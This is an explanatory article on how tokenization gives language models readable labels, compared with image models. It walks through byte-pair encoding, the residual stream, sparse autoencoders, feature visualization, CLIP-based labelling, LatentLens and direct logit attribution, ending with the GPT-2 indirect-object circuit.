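# Token-level readability as an advantage for interpreting language models

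## How does text enter and leave a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each piece of text on a fixed list is to come next. The pieces are called tokens, and the list is the model's vocabulary. Many tokens are whole English words, while others are word fragments, punctuation marks or single bytes.

Between input and output, the network handles only long vectors of numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically and nobody labels them, so interpretability researchers have to work out what they represent. Tokens help because they come with labels people can read, unlike the patches of pixels that go into an image model. How much they help depends on how the text is split into tokens and where the network converts between tokens and vectors.

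### Byte-pair encoding

A vocabulary of whole words would never be complete, because nobody has a definitive list of English words, let alone of the words in all languages (Cook, blog post, *The difference between tokens and words*). Single characters would cover everything, but they make sequences very long, and a lone "l" carries far less meaning than "love". Most current models use a vocabulary between these two extremes, usually built with byte-pair encoding, which Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* lists as the method behind Llama, Gemma and Qwen2. Gage proposed the algorithm in 1994 for compressing data, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015, *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*) adapted it to split words into pieces for machine translation.

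The algorithm uses only counts from a corpus. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson in the company's course on language models, uses a toy corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. In each round, the algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a single new token, and replaces that pair with the new token throughout the corpus.

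| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun |

Recounting the pairs at every round affects which pair is merged next. At the start, "p" followed by "u" is the second most frequent pair, with 17 occurrences. The first merge joins the "u" in "pug" to the "g", so the count for "p" followed by "u" falls to 12, and "un" is merged second instead.

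The tokenizer splits a new word into letters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" becomes "b" and "ug". The tokenizer can't encode "mug" because the toy vocabulary has no "m". Real tokenizers avoid this problem by starting from the 256 possible bytes, which can represent any text in any script. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens: 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merges, and one marker for the end of a text.

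This procedure uses no dictionary or grammar. It splits "hugs" into "hug" and "s", which happen to be a stem and a plural ending, but it splits "bug" into "b" and "ug", which are not meaningful parts of the word. Tokens are readable because strings that occur very often in English text tend to be English words. This readability is a side effect of compression, and it weakens as words get rarer.

### A real sentence

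Before any merging, practical tokenizers use a fixed rule to split the text into chunks, and merges never cross from one chunk to the next. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the chunks for GPT-4o: runs of letters, runs of one to three digits, runs of punctuation, and whitespace. A space is usually grouped with the word after it, so the token for "plays" in mid-sentence is " plays". Two words can't share a token under this rule, so even "of the" needs at least two, as *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) notes. That paper describes a tokenizer that lifts the restriction late in training.

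Cook ran the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." through GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits it into ten tokens: "Chuck", " Mang", "ione", " plays", " the", " fl", "ug", "el", "horn" and "." (Cook's list skips " the" and counts nine). Chunks don't affect one another, so ending the sentence with "at 4" only adds " at", a space and "4". The space is a separate token because this tokenizer, unlike GPT-2's, doesn't attach spaces to digits, as the examples in OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* show.

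The common words and the common first name take one token each. The surname takes two tokens, and neither is a name. The rare word takes four, and only "horn" would mean anything to a reader.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 use a newer tokenizer, o200k_base, with 200,019 tokens, about twice as many as GPT-4's. The larger vocabulary changes little for ordinary English. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) counts 13 tokens under either tokenizer for "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please.", one for each word and punctuation mark. A larger vocabulary also doesn't guarantee more readable tokens. In one of OpenAI's examples, the GPT-3 tokenizer cuts "antidisestablishmentarianism" into "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism". The newer tokenizer makes the same cuts but also splits "establishment", the most recognisable piece, into "est" and "ablishment".

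Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. GPT-2 has a single token for 127 but needs two for 677, only because of how often each string appeared in the text its tokenizer learned from. GPT-4o's tokenizer follows a rule that splits the year 1978 into "197" and "8". Other tokenizers make every digit its own token. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizer designs, describes both GPT-4o's scheme and the single-digit one.

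The same word can also have different tokens, depending on its capitalization and whether a space precedes it. In GPT-4's vocabulary " world" is number 1917 and "World" is number 10343, and nothing in the numbering connects them. Many words have no token of their own. Cook ran a standard list of American English words through the GPT-4 tokenizer and found that 6,015 became one token, 37,012 became two and 26,283 became three, so fewer than one word in ten had its own token. This probably understates the share slightly, since words on a list lack the leading space they have in running text. The 6,015 are also the most common words in the language, so they make up far more of an actual page than of a dictionary. Still, most dictionary words reach the model in pieces, which its early layers have to reassemble.

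### One token's path through the network

Each token has a number, and the network receives only that number. For example, o200k_base splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". The token " great" is number 2212.

We can send the text through gpt-oss-20b, a convenient model whose weights OpenAI has published. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model's tokenizer extends o200k to 201,088 tokens, its vectors each have 2,880 numbers, and it has 24 layers (gpt-oss-120b has 36).

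**Embedding.** The model holds a table W_E with one row per token, 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers each. The token's number is the key to its row, as Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, and training adjusts the numbers in the row. For token number x the starting vector is:

h₀ = row x of W_E

At this stage the vector encodes little more than which token it is.

**The residual stream.** From here on, the position occupied by " great" has one running vector h, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it twice:

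h ← h + Attention(norm(h), earlier positions)

h ← h + FeedForward(norm(h))

Attention brings in information from other positions, which for " great" means " is" and the three fragments of "tiktoken". The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. (In gpt-oss-20b it consists of 32 separate small networks, and a router picks four of them for each token.) Neither part overwrites the stream. Both only add, so the vector after the last layer is a plain sum:

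h_final = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₂₄ + m₂₄

where aₗ and mₗ are what attention and the feed-forward part of layer l contributed. That makes 49 vectors in total, and anyone with the weights can compute each of them separately. Later layers do respond to what earlier ones added, however, so the 49 are separable as arithmetic but not independent as causes.

**Normalization.** The stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so the model rescales it before each block and once more at the end. The gpt-oss models divide by the root mean square:

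norm(h) = g × h / √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is 2,880 and g is a trained scale for each coordinate. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large addition from one layer can shrink another layer's contribution. This makes it slightly harder to credit each layer separately.

**Unembedding.** A second table, W_U, again has one row of 2,880 numbers for each token. The model multiplies it by the normalized vector:

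z = W_U norm(h_final)

The result is a list of 201,088 scores, called logits. A token's logit is the dot product of that token's row with the final vector, so it is high when the two point the same way. In this example, the relevant row is row 0, which belongs to "!".

**Softmax.** The last step turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials would be about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities exactly as they were. A logit therefore means something only in comparison with other logits.

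The program that runs the model then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities or a sharpened version of them, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. It turns the chosen numbers back into text by looking up their bytes. Occasionally a single token has no readable form. For example, o200k_base splits the Japanese character 誕 into two tokens, and neither is readable without the other.

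In each gpt-oss model, W_E and W_U together hold 1.16 billion numbers, the total for two separate tables of 201,088 by 2,880. Each token therefore has two vectors, one for input and another for output, and they need not be similar. There are about 70 times as many tokens as dimensions in each vector, so the rows of W_U can't all be at right angles to each other, and a vector that scores high for one token will also score fairly high for many others.

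### From a vector to a concept

In many experiments, a concept behaves roughly like a direction in the residual stream, meaning that the activation extends further along some vector v when the concept is present, and adding v strengthens the concept. The stream's 2,880 coordinates don't correspond to 2,880 separate concepts. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, connects the idea of concepts as directions with the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

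A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions without deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, under pressure to use only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with almost every f equal to zero

Each direction d in the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder feature, and f is how active it is on a given token. The features come without names, so someone has to name each one after training, typically by looking at the texts that activate it.

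Finding a concept in a vector doesn't establish that the model does anything with it. A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, may detect from the residual stream that a passage is in Spanish, yet that information could be an idle by-product that no later layer reads. To find out, researchers change the vector and watch the output. There are three common ways of doing this:

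- Ablation removes something. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is h ← h − (h·v)v, and if the model's answer survives, it probably didn't depend on v.
- Patching replaces an activation, or one component of it, with the value from a different input. If the output shifts towards what the other input would have produced, the replaced part carried the difference.
- Steering adds a direction, h ← h + αv, with α setting the strength. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic added a direction for "lightning" in this way while its model Claude read a question about whether it noticed an injected thought, and Claude answered that the thought was about lightning.

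An Anthropic experiment recounted in *J-Space* shows why the distinction matters. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish. Claude apparently used the representation for the first task but not the second, and a probe alone would not have revealed this difference. Edits also have a weakness. A strong enough ablation can damage the model's coherence generally, and a wrong answer is then weak evidence about the role of the particular direction removed.

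### Where tokens touch the network

These vectors connect to readable tokens at the model's input and output. Every position starts as the row for one known token, and every output logit belongs to one known token. The sum above can help identify which layers raised a given logit.

The third place is inside the network. A researcher can apply W_U to any vector of the right length, such as the residual stream from layer 12 or the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature, and sort all 201,088 tokens by score to get a ranked list of words or fragments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper behind the Spanish experiment, reads intermediate layers this way, after correcting for the remaining layers' average effect on the vector. Some such correction seems necessary in the earlier layers because their vectors are not yet in the form that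 W_U fits. A random vector would also produce a ranked list, so the list needs the same causal checks as any other reading of a vector.

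## Why might tokens be easier to interpret than pixels?

Most tokens have a name that people can read, and pixels don't. This is one reason to expect more progress with language models than with image models. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each token is one item on a finite list, and people can read most of the items.
2. A language model has a separate vector for each token at the input and a separate logit for each token at the output.
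3. A pixel is a few colour values, and a patch is a block of pixels. Neither has a name, and an image model keeps no table of them.
4. Therefore some quantities in a language model come with readable labels that an image model lacks, which should make the language model easier to interpret.

These premises don't establish that tokens are easier to interpret than pixels. Labels on a network's inputs and outputs help researchers understand the layers in between only if they can connect those layers to the labels. Images may also have advantages that outweigh the labels.

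### A transformer without a vocabulary

The vision transformer (ViT) is a clean comparison because it is almost the same network as a language model. It has a residual stream, attention and feed-forward layers, but its sequence is made of square image patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image, cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches, gives 196 positions.

Each patch is a list p of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. The model multiplies this list by a trained matrix E and adds a vector for the patch's place in the picture:

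h₀ = E p + position vector

This step doesn't use a table of patches. If each of a patch's 768 numbers can take 256 values, there are 256⁷⁶⁸ possible patches (about 10¹⁸⁴⁹), and two photographs will almost never share one outside blank areas. A researcher who finds that gpt-oss-20b reacts to " great" can read the token and collect thousands of other texts in which exactly the same vector entered the model, but can do neither with a patch.

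The mathematical difference is smaller than it sounds, because looking up row x of W_E gives the same result as multiplying W_E by a list with a 1 in place x and zeros elsewhere. Each column of E also corresponds to something we can name, such as the red value of the patch's top left pixel, but that name isn't much use because one red value means almost nothing to a person.

The argument that tokens are easier to interpret than pixels depends on tokens being meaningful as well as discrete. Some image models convert image patches into codes from a finite codebook. These codes are as discrete as tokens, but nobody can tell what a code stands for without looking at the images that produce it.

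Image models differ a lot in their outputs. Many classifiers are trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with captions, so that the vector for a picture ends up close to the vector for its caption. Meta trained DINOv2 on pictures alone.

| Model | Input at each position | Output | Readable labels at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
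| gpt-oss-20b | one of 201,088 tokens | a score for every token, at every position | 201,088 tokens |
| ViT classifier | a patch | a score for every class, once per image | 1,000 class names |
| CLIP | a patch | one vector per image | any sentence, by comparing vectors |
| DINOv2 | a patch | vectors | none |

The third premise therefore holds for the input of all these image models, but for the output of only some. A classifier has labels, but far fewer, and it applies them to the whole image.

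### Do readable tokens skip the hard part?

Some interpretability researchers agree that tokens are easy to read but consider this a reason to study images instead. Text is already a high-level description. Before a language model receives a sentence about a dog, someone has seen the dog, distinguished it from the background and chosen a word for it. Studying text therefore leaves out much of what needs explaining if the aim is to learn how a network represents the physical world.

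If a researcher finds a statistical relation between "human" and "dog" inside a language model, that relation is a fact about how people use the two words. How it relates to actual people and dogs is a further and probably difficult question. In an image generator trained on photographs, a relation between the human parts and the dog parts of a picture is much closer to a fact about where dogs tend to be when people are around.

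Others reply that pixels are a poor starting point. A photograph records colour values from one angle in one light, and a network has to work out from them that the object is a chair before it can do anything useful. People mostly think in terms of things like chairs, which text names directly, so text maps more naturally onto human concepts. The advocates of images agree with this description, but they want to explain how the network gets from colour values to the chair.

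I̶n̶ practice the two sides want different things.

Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a certain answer loses nothing by starting from tokens, because the answer consists of tokens. Tokens are less useful for checking whether a network's concept of a person matches actual people, since that requires a link to the world and a token provides only a link to a word. Other questions, such as whether networks organise themselves into separate modules, may not depend much on the kind of data. Tokens can still be easier to read than pixels, but how much that helps depends on the question.

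Another worry is that readable tokens mislead researchers, who naturally pick a concept that already has a name and look for the part of the model that computes it. This approach can miss concepts without names, and a language model may well use many of them. The gap is easier to notice with an image generator, because viewers recognise far more structure in its pictures than they have words for. The worry seems reasonable, but it is hard to test.

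The correct output is also easier to know for some image models than for language models. An image autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, should output the original picture. But nobody can say what probability " Tokyo" ought to have after "I would like to buy a train ticket to". A researcher can see that some component raises the logit for " Tokyo" and that this makes sense, but can't check whether it raises the logit by the right amount. This difference comes from the task more than from the pixels, since image classifiers have no known correct logits either, and one can build autoencoders for text.

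Image models also have an advantage in size. An image generator that produces impressive pictures is usually much smaller than a language model that produces comparably impressive text, so there is less to interpret.

### Optimising a picture

People take in a picture at a glance, and a computer can change a picture gradually. Feature visualization uses both facts. To find out what a unit in an image model responds to, researchers search for the input x that maximises the unit's activation f(x):

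x* = argmax f(x)

They can't try every picture, so they start with one, often random noise, and repeatedly nudge its pixels in the direction that increases the activation fastest:

x ← x + η ∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel, and η sets the size of the step. As described in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), the procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. It finds a local maximum, so another image might activate the unit more strongly. If the resulting image is full of floppy ears, the unit probably has something to do with them.

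Text doesn't allow this directly, because a slightly altered vector for " dog" belongs to no token, whereas a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, identified this obstacle and tried to get around it by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search. They used a function called the Gumbel softmax to push the mixture towards a single token. On Imaginet, a small model with a language part and a visual part, the resulting phrases activated neurons more strongly than phrases they found by searching a corpus.

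Another option is to optimise the input vectors freely, letting them lie anywhere in the embedding space. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls such inputs "soft tokens". This makes the search smooth again, but the result is no longer readable. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that replacing each optimised vector with the nearest real token doesn't reliably help, because the real tokens may barely activate the unit.

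Thompson and colleagues search among real tokens instead. Their objective for a prompt t of n tokens is:

L(t) = f(t) + (λ/n)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after the tokens before it. The second part rewards fluent text, and λ sets how much fluency counts. The search keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with a different λ, and repeats these steps 300 times:

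1. Use gradients to estimate which tokens would improve the objective at each position, and keep the 512 most promising.
2. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at a time with a promising one.
3. For each λ, keep the variant with the highest objective.

They tried this on Pythia-12B, an open language model. In one test, they looked for prompts that would make "dog" the next token, and excluded any prompt that contained the word. A fairly readable result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which put "dog" 0.97 logits ahead of the next most likely token. The strongest prompt put it 4.62 logits ahead but was mostly gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model, was 18,840, while ordinary text of this length has a perplexity of around 40.

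Another neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". A search through ordinary text could easily have missed the misspelling. However, this pattern was clear only for activations above 5, and many unrelated prompts produced weaker ones. The method is also unreliable, with the highest activation varying from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on 715 tasks in *ContextBench* and found that they still struggle to achieve both activation and fluency. One task was to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that experts would find the plan "rash" and not "sound". The optimiser produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache.", which raised the score for "rash" through the word's medical meaning. Graham and colleagues improved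 the trade-off by letting other language models propose more natural wording during the search, but image researchers don't need this kind of help to produce a picture that people can look at.

### How well do people understand image units?

A striking picture may still explain a unit poorly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) describes an experiment in which people predicted which images would activate a unit. Participants were right 82% of the time when guided by pictures optimised to activate the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when guided by ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same unit.

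Finding strongly activating examples in a dataset works for text as well as for images, and researchers routinely interpret a language model's units by reading the passages that activate them most. Images are much easier to optimise than text, but optimised images are not the most helpful explanation. The main benefit of optimisation may be finding triggers that a dataset lacks, such as the misspelling "exmaple".

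The 82% may also overstate how well people understand the units. In this kind of test, participants see examples that activate a unit strongly and examples that activate it weakly, then choose between two new images. They can sometimes choose correctly by working out what the unit does not respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this by replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Accuracy would have fallen to 50% if participants had relied only on the strongly activating images, but it was 60% for one model and 53.6% for another.

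Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this flaw. Participants saw an optimised picture, nine photographs that activated a sparse autoencoder feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. For the clicks, 50 means chance:

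| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.433 |

People can evidently learn a good deal about image features without tokens to name them. Training on captions didn't make the features easier to understand, since CLIP and SigLIP both scored below ViT-B. The best predictor of how easy features were to understand was how concentrated their activity was within the image, though with only six models this correlation is suggestive at most.

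Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Pictures can evidently give people a false sense of understanding too, so that worry isn't specific to language.

No study seems to have tested people on text units and image units under the same conditions. The clicking task could probably be adapted to text by having participants mark the word in a new passage where they expect a feature to be active. Until someone does this, the claim that people understand text units better rests on indirect evidence.

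### An image classifier's thousand words

Researchers can also test the argument by applying text methods to image models and checking which ones fail. Prisma is a software library for this purpose. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, its developer, Joseph, describes it as infrastructure for studying circuits in vision and multimodal models.

The emoji logit lens adapts the logit lens, a tool that applies a language model's final output step to an intermediate layer. A vision transformer (ViT) classifier normally makes its prediction from the class token, an extra position that gathers information from all the image patches. The emoji logit lens instead applies the final step to the vector of an ordinary patch, scores it against the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and shows the top class as an emoji.

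In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the lens labels the patches showing the cat as a cat and those showing the toilet as a toilet, giving a rough map of the objects. This is surprising because the classifier's training required only one label for the whole image. The lens also shows how the prediction changes through the network. Just before the ninth block, the top prediction for the animal is a dog, and by the tenth it is a cat.

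The small vocabulary causes obvious mistakes. In another picture, the centre of a green apple comes out as a bagel, and a group of children comes out as "abaya", a type of robe. The final step has to output one of its 1,000 classes, even when none fits well. The model may have misidentified the apple as a bagel, or "bagel" may only have been the closest class available for a smooth round surface. These few examples were also chosen by eye, so they don't show how often the lens is right.

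Interpretability methods transfer more easily to vision models if they don't need a vocabulary. In a Prisma experiment, patching the output of a single attention head at the class token changed a prediction from tabby cat to Border Collie. The experiment needed class names only to describe the prediction.

### Borrowing names from captions

CLIP places pictures and sentences in the same space, so a researcher can compare a vector from its image encoder with the vector of any sentence instead of relying on a fixed list of classes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used such comparisons to describe individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

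"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" writes CLIP's image vector as a sum of its layers' contributions, as with gpt-oss-20b, and splits each attention layer's contribution further by head and by image patch. In the paper's main model, replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Nearly all the direct effect on accuracy came from the last four attention layers.

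To name what a head in those layers does, they wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT, and the head's outputs for many images. It then works as follows:

1. Find the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's outputs.
2. Add it to the head's list, and subtract that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions.
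3. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The top descriptions for one head included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so the head appears to deal with shapes. Other heads appear to deal with colours, counting or geographical locations.

Gandelsman and colleagues then kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 chosen descriptions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 75.25% to 72.77%. This is limited evidence for the labels, because each head in this model can write to at most 64 dimensions, so any 60 independent directions would preserve most of its output. However, the descriptions did better than random directions at every list length.

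Their causal test is more convincing. The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and models often classify the birds by the background. The researchers switched off the heads whose descriptions concerned locations, and accuracy in the worst-performing group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. When they switched off ten random heads instead, accuracy reached 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In a larger CLIP model, switching off the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

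Many heads had no clear role, perhaps partly because TextSpan can only choose from a list of candidate descriptions. The researchers also added descriptions for patterns they had already noticed, which made those patterns easier to find.

TextSpan works on contributions to the final vector, while Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, label patches in intermediate layers. They pass a patch's vector through the remaining layers with attention between positions turned off, so that it can't pick up information from other patches, and then look for the text nearest to the resulting vector.

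The researchers tested the labels on satellite pictures of forests with the word "ocean" written across them. CLIP classified only 1% of these as forest. When the researchers blanked out the vectors whose labels mentioned text or words, it classified 98% as forest, compared with 17% when they blanked out random vectors. So these labels identified something CLIP was using.

Both methods depend on CLIP's training with captions. Joseph calls the resulting labels "free" and notes that DINOv2 and ordinary ViTs don't have them. A researcher can train a small network to translate another model's vectors into CLIP's space, but the labels then inherit CLIP's biases.

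Asking a multimodal chatbot to describe the images that activate a unit avoids the shared space, but the chatbot may describe the wrong part of the images. When Joseph and collaborators gave GPT-4o images in which a unit responded to branches in the background, GPT-4o described the faces and bodies of the animals in front.

### Image patches inside a language model

Many vision-language models combine a vision encoder with a language model. The encoder turns each image patch into a vector, and a small trained network called a projector converts that vector into an input for the language model. Each patch then has its own position in the residual stream, alongside the words of the user's question, but it doesn't correspond to a token. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that some neurons in such models respond only to image positions, some only to text,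 and some to both.

Since patches and words share the same stream, it is possible to read a patch with the language model's vocabulary. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three ways of doing so in 15 vision-language models:

- EmbeddingLens looks for the most similar rows of the input table W_E.
- The logit lens scores the patch's vector with the output table W_U.
- LatentLens, their own method, looks for the most similar vectors among words in context. They ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored the vectors of the words at several layers.

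For each patch, GPT-5 received the image with the relevant area marked and the top five words from one of the methods, then judged whether any of the words fitted. The researchers compared 1,020 of these judgments with human ones and found substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

Across models and layers, GPT-5 judged an average of 68% of patches interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. The logit lens did worst in the early layers, where it made fewer than a quarter of patches readable in the nine models the researchers assembled themselves. It often did much better in later layers, reaching 60–80% in some models. Its low average therefore reflects the limits of the method more than the patches themselves.

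The standard for success was lenient, since one fitting word out of five was enough and it could describe something elsewhere in the image. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, so the paper's claim that most patches are interpretable in every model doesn't hold for those two. Krojer and colleagues leave open whether the models use the information that LatentLens finds.

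Even so, the comparison shows that a vocabulary can be a poor set of labels for vectors in a language model's own residual stream. One reason is that W_U is for predicting the next token. On an image containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" for the relevant patch, while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. Another reason is that a vocabulary contains many word fragments. For a picture of a church tower, the best match can be one piece of "belfry", which is split into "b", "elf" and "ry". LatentLens stores the whole caption, so it can recover the full word.

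## How can an output token be traced to the parts of the model that produced it?

The final residual-stream vector is a sum of contributions from the parts of the model, so to see why " Tokyo" got a high logit, a researcher can split the logit into the amount each part added. This method, called direct logit attribution, needs one run of the model and no extra training. Its results are easy to over-interpret, because a part can strongly affect a prediction while adding almost nothing directly to the logit.

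### Splitting a logit

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream. In gpt-oss-20b the coarsest components are the starting vector and the 48 outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. A researcher can also go finer, since an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs and a feed-forward layer's output is mostly the sum of what its neurons write. Whatever the level of detail, the final vector is:

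h_final = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ

Write σ for the root mean square of h_final, the number the model divides by before the last step, and u_t for the row of W_U that belongs to token t. The token's logit is then:

z_t = u_t · (g × h_final) / σ

Replacing h_final with the sum gives one term per component:

z_t = u_t · (g × c₀) / σ + u_t · (g × c₁) / σ + … + u_t · (g × cₙ) / σ

Each term is that component's direct contribution to the logit. The only difficulty is that σ depends on all the components together. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023), a study of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, holds σ at the value it had during the run, so the terms add up to the logit. Subtracting a component's term doesn't give the logit the model would have produced without that component, because removing it would also have changed σ.

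### Comparing two names

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a component that added 5 to every logit would get a large credit for changing nothing. McGrath and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The other common solution is to choose two tokens, A and B, and split the difference between their logits:

z_A − z_B = sum over components of (u_A − u_B) · (g × cᵢ) / σ

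Anything that raises all logits equally cancels out of the difference between the logits of tokens A and B. This difference equals the logarithm of p_A / p_B, the odds of A against B.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tiny model has two numbers per vector and four components, and g is 1 for both coordinates. The candidate output tokens are " Anna", whose row in W_U is (3, 1), and " Paul", whose row is (1, 2). The components add up to (7, 1), so σ = √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5.

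| Component (invented) | Vector | Added to " Anna" | Added to " Paul" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Head 1 | (7, −1) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Head 2 | (−2, 0) | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Feed-forward layer | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The logit difference of 2.6 makes " Anna" about 13 times as probable as " Paul" (e^2.6 ≈ 13.5). Head 1 contributes most of this difference, and head 2 reduces it. The feed-forward layer adds nothing to the difference because it raises both names' logits equally, but it may be why the model outputs a name rather than " the". A logit difference explains only the choice between two tokens, so each part's contribution would change if " Anna" were compared with a different token.

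Holding σ fixed can misstate the effect of removing a component. In the example, the components other than head 1 add up to (0, 2), so removing head 1 lowers σ from 5 to about 1.4, and " Paul" leads by 1.4. Subtracting head 1's share from the total while keeping σ at 5 gives a lead of only 0.4. Real models have far more components, and removing one usually changes σ by much less.

### Who got the drink?

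The best-known use of these ideas is an early study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names. Over 100,000 examples, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The right name's mean probability was 49%.

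Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers but not through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them raised the logit of the right name, and two lowered it.

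The three helpful heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. Their average attention to "Mary" was 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed along that name's row of W_U (a correlation above 0.81). In a separate test, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

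The two opposing heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from the high loss of a confident wrong prediction.

Readable tokens gave Wang and colleagues two meaningful directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions and let them measure whether a head copies the name it attends to. But these measurements explain only the last step. Earlier heads cause the name movers to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". One group detects that "John" has occurred twice, and another uses that information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". These earlier heads act by changing where later heads attend, so the researchers had to find them by patching.

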